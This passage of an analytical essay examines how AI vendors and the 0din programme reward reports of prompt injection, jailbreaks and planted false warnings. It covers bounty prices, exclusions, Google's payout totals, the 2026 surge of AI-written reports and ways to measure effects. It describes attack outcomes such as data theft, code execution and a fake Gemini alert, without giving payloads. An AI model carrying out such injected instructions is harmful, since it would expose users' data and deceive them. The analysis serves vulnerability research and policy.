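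Sometimes a researcher can't safely prove that a flaw can be exploited. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and had valid reports closed as Informative. The triagers wanted proof of exploitation, which would have required GitGuardian to carry out a real attack. A researcher who reports a flaw that produces a false bank warning has a similar problem, because proof would require deceiving a customer.

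### Publishing, selling or keeping quiet

FireTail, Mindgard and others published findings after vendors rejected their reports. The rejections may not have caused the publication, because security companies also publish findings that vendors have accepted.

The evidence on selling to criminals is old and indirect. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that prices in an underground market for attacks on conventional software matched or exceeded those in legitimate markets. A reliable attack that steals mail after one click might well find a buyer there, but a false bank warning probably wouldn't fetch much, because fraudsters can write their own. One hunter whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that exploiting bugs becomes more attractive when a programme frustrates him.

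Two of the 24 interviewees said they might not report a potential bug, to avoid a disagreement about scope. This is the most direct evidence that disputes discourage reporting. But the interviews covered bug bounties in general, and two people are too few to show how common this reluctance is.

However, some evidence suggests that excluding a kind of flaw does not end researchers' interest in it. Google excluded jailbreaks from its first AI bounty rules, but Brown and Jaycox report that many researchers kept finding them and asked the company to accept more kinds of flaw. Google could count only the researchers who stayed in contact, though, and jailbreaks attract academics and hobbyists who may not care about a bounty.

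### What 0din buys

A researcher who expects a vendor to refuse her finding has at least one lawful alternative. 0din, the Mozilla programme that published the fake Gemini security alert, pays for flaws in other companies' AI products. 0din's *Program Scope* set these prices for applications in April 2026:

| What an injected prompt achieves | Price |
|---|---|
| Reads and discloses data without permission | $1,000 to $5,000 |
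| Changes or deletes data without permission | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| Runs code or commands without permission | $5,000 to $15,000 |

The list of applications covered Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Kiro, Google's Antigravity, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Perplexity's Comet browser, Cursor and Windsurf. It did not include Claude Code or Codex, the subjects of the reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had turned down. 0din's terms, updated on 2 October 2026, are broader and cover commonly used applications from companies including Anthropic.

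Neither document excludes attacks that need a click or deceive the user, but 0din may pay less for them, since it counted the need for user interaction against the fake Gemini alert. 0din's prices are also sometimes lower than a vendor's. Microsoft lists $6,000 for an Important flaw that discloses information through Copilot. Under its October terms, 0din grades such flaws Low to Medium and generally pays no more than $2,500 for a Medium flaw.

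False answers are harder to classify. 0din's scope page puts flaws that affect only a model's output in the model category instead of the application category. The terms for that category list "content manipulation", which includes getting misleading data into a model's output, with a starting grade of High. That would be worth up to $5,000, much more than Google or Microsoft would normally pay for a false bank warning. But the flaw has to be in the model itself, not the software around it, and a triager could argue that an email assistant's failure to remove hidden text is a software flaw.

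The application list also includes Gemini in Google Workspace, the product in the alert that Figueroa published, but with the note "Prompt Injection: N/A". 0din doesn't explain the note. If it means 0din no longer buys prompt injections in that product, a researcher with the same finding today might get nothing from either company.

0din has a use for flaws that a vendor would not repair. According to its bounty page, validated submissions feed its own security products, including a scanner and a collection of test attacks. A new wording of an old trick may be valuable to a company that sells detection, even if the vendor learns nothing new from it. 0din also has a rule for duplicate reports, which are a problem for Google. For flaws rated Medium or higher, researchers who submit the same finding within seven days share the bounty.

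0din will also tell a researcher within three business days, from a short abstract, whether a finding is in scope and roughly what it would earn. She needs to ask early, because 0din requires findings to be previously unreported. Read literally, that rule prevents her from selling to 0din after a vendor has refused the finding, so a vendor's exclusion can lead her to 0din only if she knows about it before she reports.

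The vendor may still learn of the flaw, because 0din tries to notify the vendor after reaching an agreement with the researcher. The vendor can ask for the full report. For flaws in applications, 0din then gives the vendor up to 120 days to fix them before publishing.

### Google's totals for AI flaws

Google has published more about its AI rewards than most companies. In the first year after it set criteria for AI flaws, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. Roughly 23 of the reports, about one in six, led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other programmes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that total AI rewards had passed $430,000 by 6 October 2025.

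Google's latest totals, published in March 2026, cover 2025. Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. News sites disagree on how much of that came from the separate AI programme that opened in October. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000.

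This growth doesn't show that Google's exclusions do little harm, or that its clearer rules of October 2025 worked. In April 2025, Google invited researchers to a live hacking event in Tokyo that produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. That is about $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 in the first year. The event accounts for nearly half of the 2025 total, and Google held it for reasons unrelated to whether false warnings earn money.

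The published figures probably count different things, because the first year's $50,000 and Tokyo's $400,000 add up to more than the $430,000 that Google reported for the whole period to October 2025. During these two years Google also released new AI products and changed its reward amounts, and researchers got better tools.

The effect of one exclusion could be too small to notice in figures like these. Suppose Google's refusal to pay for misleading summaries discouraged 50 reports in 2025 that would have earned $500 each. Google would have no record of those reports, and the missing $25,000 would be less than 3% of the year's AI rewards.

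### The flood of reports in 2026

Since early 2026, vendors have changed their rules mostly because the number of reports has grown. AI tools made reports much easier to write but not to check. Bounty platforms said that submissions had more than doubled since early in the year, according to *MobileCybench* (2026). Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks.

Triagers now receive more reports of real flaws as well as more false ones. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that the share of open-source bug reports with AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated demonstrations in such reports, compared with 5% of the others. At curl, the share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, but quality later rose so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good reports.

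Three large companies responded in the second half of 2026:

- GitHub (2026) divided its bounty in two from 27 July. Researchers with a strong record can join an invitation-only programme that pays $20,000 for a High flaw and $7,500 for a Medium one. The public programme pays $5,000 and $2,000. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four submissions while they establish a record.
- Apple limited the number of reports that a researcher can have open at once, after unchecked AI findings filled its queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
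- Google's freeze on product reports in its open-source programme took effect on 1 October. Markovic reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

All three companies gave the volume or quality of reports as their reason. None blamed reports of social engineering, and there is no evidence that such reports caused the changes.

The limits could still affect those reports. Before them, a researcher who sent a doubtful finding risked little more than some time and perhaps a few reputation points. If she has only four submissions, or a fixed number of open reports, she has good reason to send findings the vendor would probably accept before ones it may dismiss as user error. GitHub's fixed amounts also make disputes over severity matter more. If a required click moves a flaw from High to Medium, the researcher loses 60% of the public reward, and GitHub can no longer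 compromise within a range, although it can still add a bonus.

Triagers' incentives have changed too. Triagers with long queues save time when they can close a report without reproducing the attack, and the rule "Requires unlikely user interaction" often lets them do so after reading the description. It is unknown whether they have applied the rule more strictly since the flood of reports began.

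Oyama and colleagues model the trade-off for vendors. In their model, a limit on submissions works like an entry fee. It puts off researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. Researchers join until the expected gain from taking part equals the fee, so a higher fee means fewer researchers. The vendor's expected cost has three parts:

cost = damage from attacks + bounties + β × total search effort by researchers

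Here β is the burden of reviewing the reports that a unit of search effort produces. In the main example, the higher fee shrinks the pool of expert researchers by two-thirds. If reviewing reports costs nothing (β = 0), the vendor's cost rises by 9%, because attackers find more flaws first. The limit saves the vendor money only when β exceeds about 0.21.

That threshold has no real-world unit, so a vendor can't look up whether its programme is above or below it. The result also assumes that the vendor leaves its bounties unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that adjusts them after the new limit never gains from the limit. Like the fee, an exclusion for user interaction makes research less rewarding while attackers carry on as before. But the exclusion affects only one kind of flaw, and researchers can switch to another.

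### GitHub's rule on trust

One rule change in 2026 does address what the victim has to do. In May, two months before it changed its rewards, GitHub explained that it shares responsibility for security with its users. If an attack requires the victim to "actively seek out and engage with" an attacker's content, GitHub considers the decision to trust that content to be the security boundary. Its examples include a user copying a malicious project to their computer, and prompt injection through content the user chose to give an AI tool.

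GitHub's rule could exclude more than Microsoft's rules for Copilot do, even though Microsoft owns GitHub. Microsoft can rate a theft Critical even if the user had to ask for a summary first. Under GitHub's wording, a developer who asks an AI tool to analyse a stranger's code has chosen to trust that code, and whatever the tool does next may be her responsibility. The rule is less clear about uninvited content, such as a hostile bug report that a stranger files on the developer's project. GitHub still wants reports of attacks that get past its security controls without requiring users to actively trust malicious content.

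GitHub published this explanation in the same post as its complaint about low-quality reports, but treated the two as separate problems. It described the reports about users' choices as frequent, "often well-written" and technically accurate. It did not say how many of these reports it receives or whether AI tools had increased their number.

The post also replaced money with merchandise for reports that show no significant security impact but lead GitHub to change its code or documentation. A researcher who persuades GitHub to reword a misleading prompt could therefore receive only merchandise. Hunters in the survey by Akgul and colleagues ranked such gifts as the least important benefit of bug bounties.

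### How to measure the effect

A vendor could learn a good deal by changing one exclusion and leaving everything else alone. Suppose it announces that it will now pay for reports of planted false warnings. It could then compare the number of valid reports of this kind before and after the announcement, but in 2026 the number would probably have risen anyway. A better measure compares the growth with that of other reports:

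effect = (affected reports after / before) ÷ (other reports after / before)

If affected reports rise from 40 to 100 while other reports rise from 200 to 400, affected reports have grown by a factor of 2.5 and the others by a factor of 2. The effect is the ratio of these factors, 1.25, which means there are 25% more affected reports than if they had followed the general trend.

The reports used for comparison should come from a different programme. If researchers switch from looking for zero-click attacks to looking for false warnings, there will be fewer zero-click reports, and a comparison with those reports will exaggerate the effect. Wang and colleagues found that very few researchers moved between Google's programmes, which makes a separate programme a reasonable comparison. The vendor would also need to have staff classify each report by what the attack did, without knowing the report's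 date. Otherwise the results could reflect a change in how researchers label the same findings.

The biggest obstacle to measuring an effect is the small number of reports. Even if nothing else changed, a study would need about 280 affected reports from before the announcement to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase. That is twice the total number of AI reports Google received in its first year.

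A platform could measure this effect faster by running an experiment. HackerOne's customers can already choose to accept findings on its default exclusion list. HackerOne could recruit 100 companies with AI assistants, pick half of them at random to start accepting reports of false warnings immediately, and have the others wait six months. Both groups would be exposed to the same surge in AI-written reports, so it would not distort the comparison. HackerOne could also count the invalid reports and the hours that triagers spend on them, since vendors fear that extra work most.

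This would still miss findings that researchers never submit to anyone. To estimate those, HackerOne could survey the participating researchers anonymously, before and after the change, about what they had found but decided not to report. Microsoft could attempt a rougher before-and-after comparison with its existing records, because it began paying for Moderate Copilot flaws in February 2025, before the flood. It knows how many such reports it received before and after that date and how many of the attacks needed a click.
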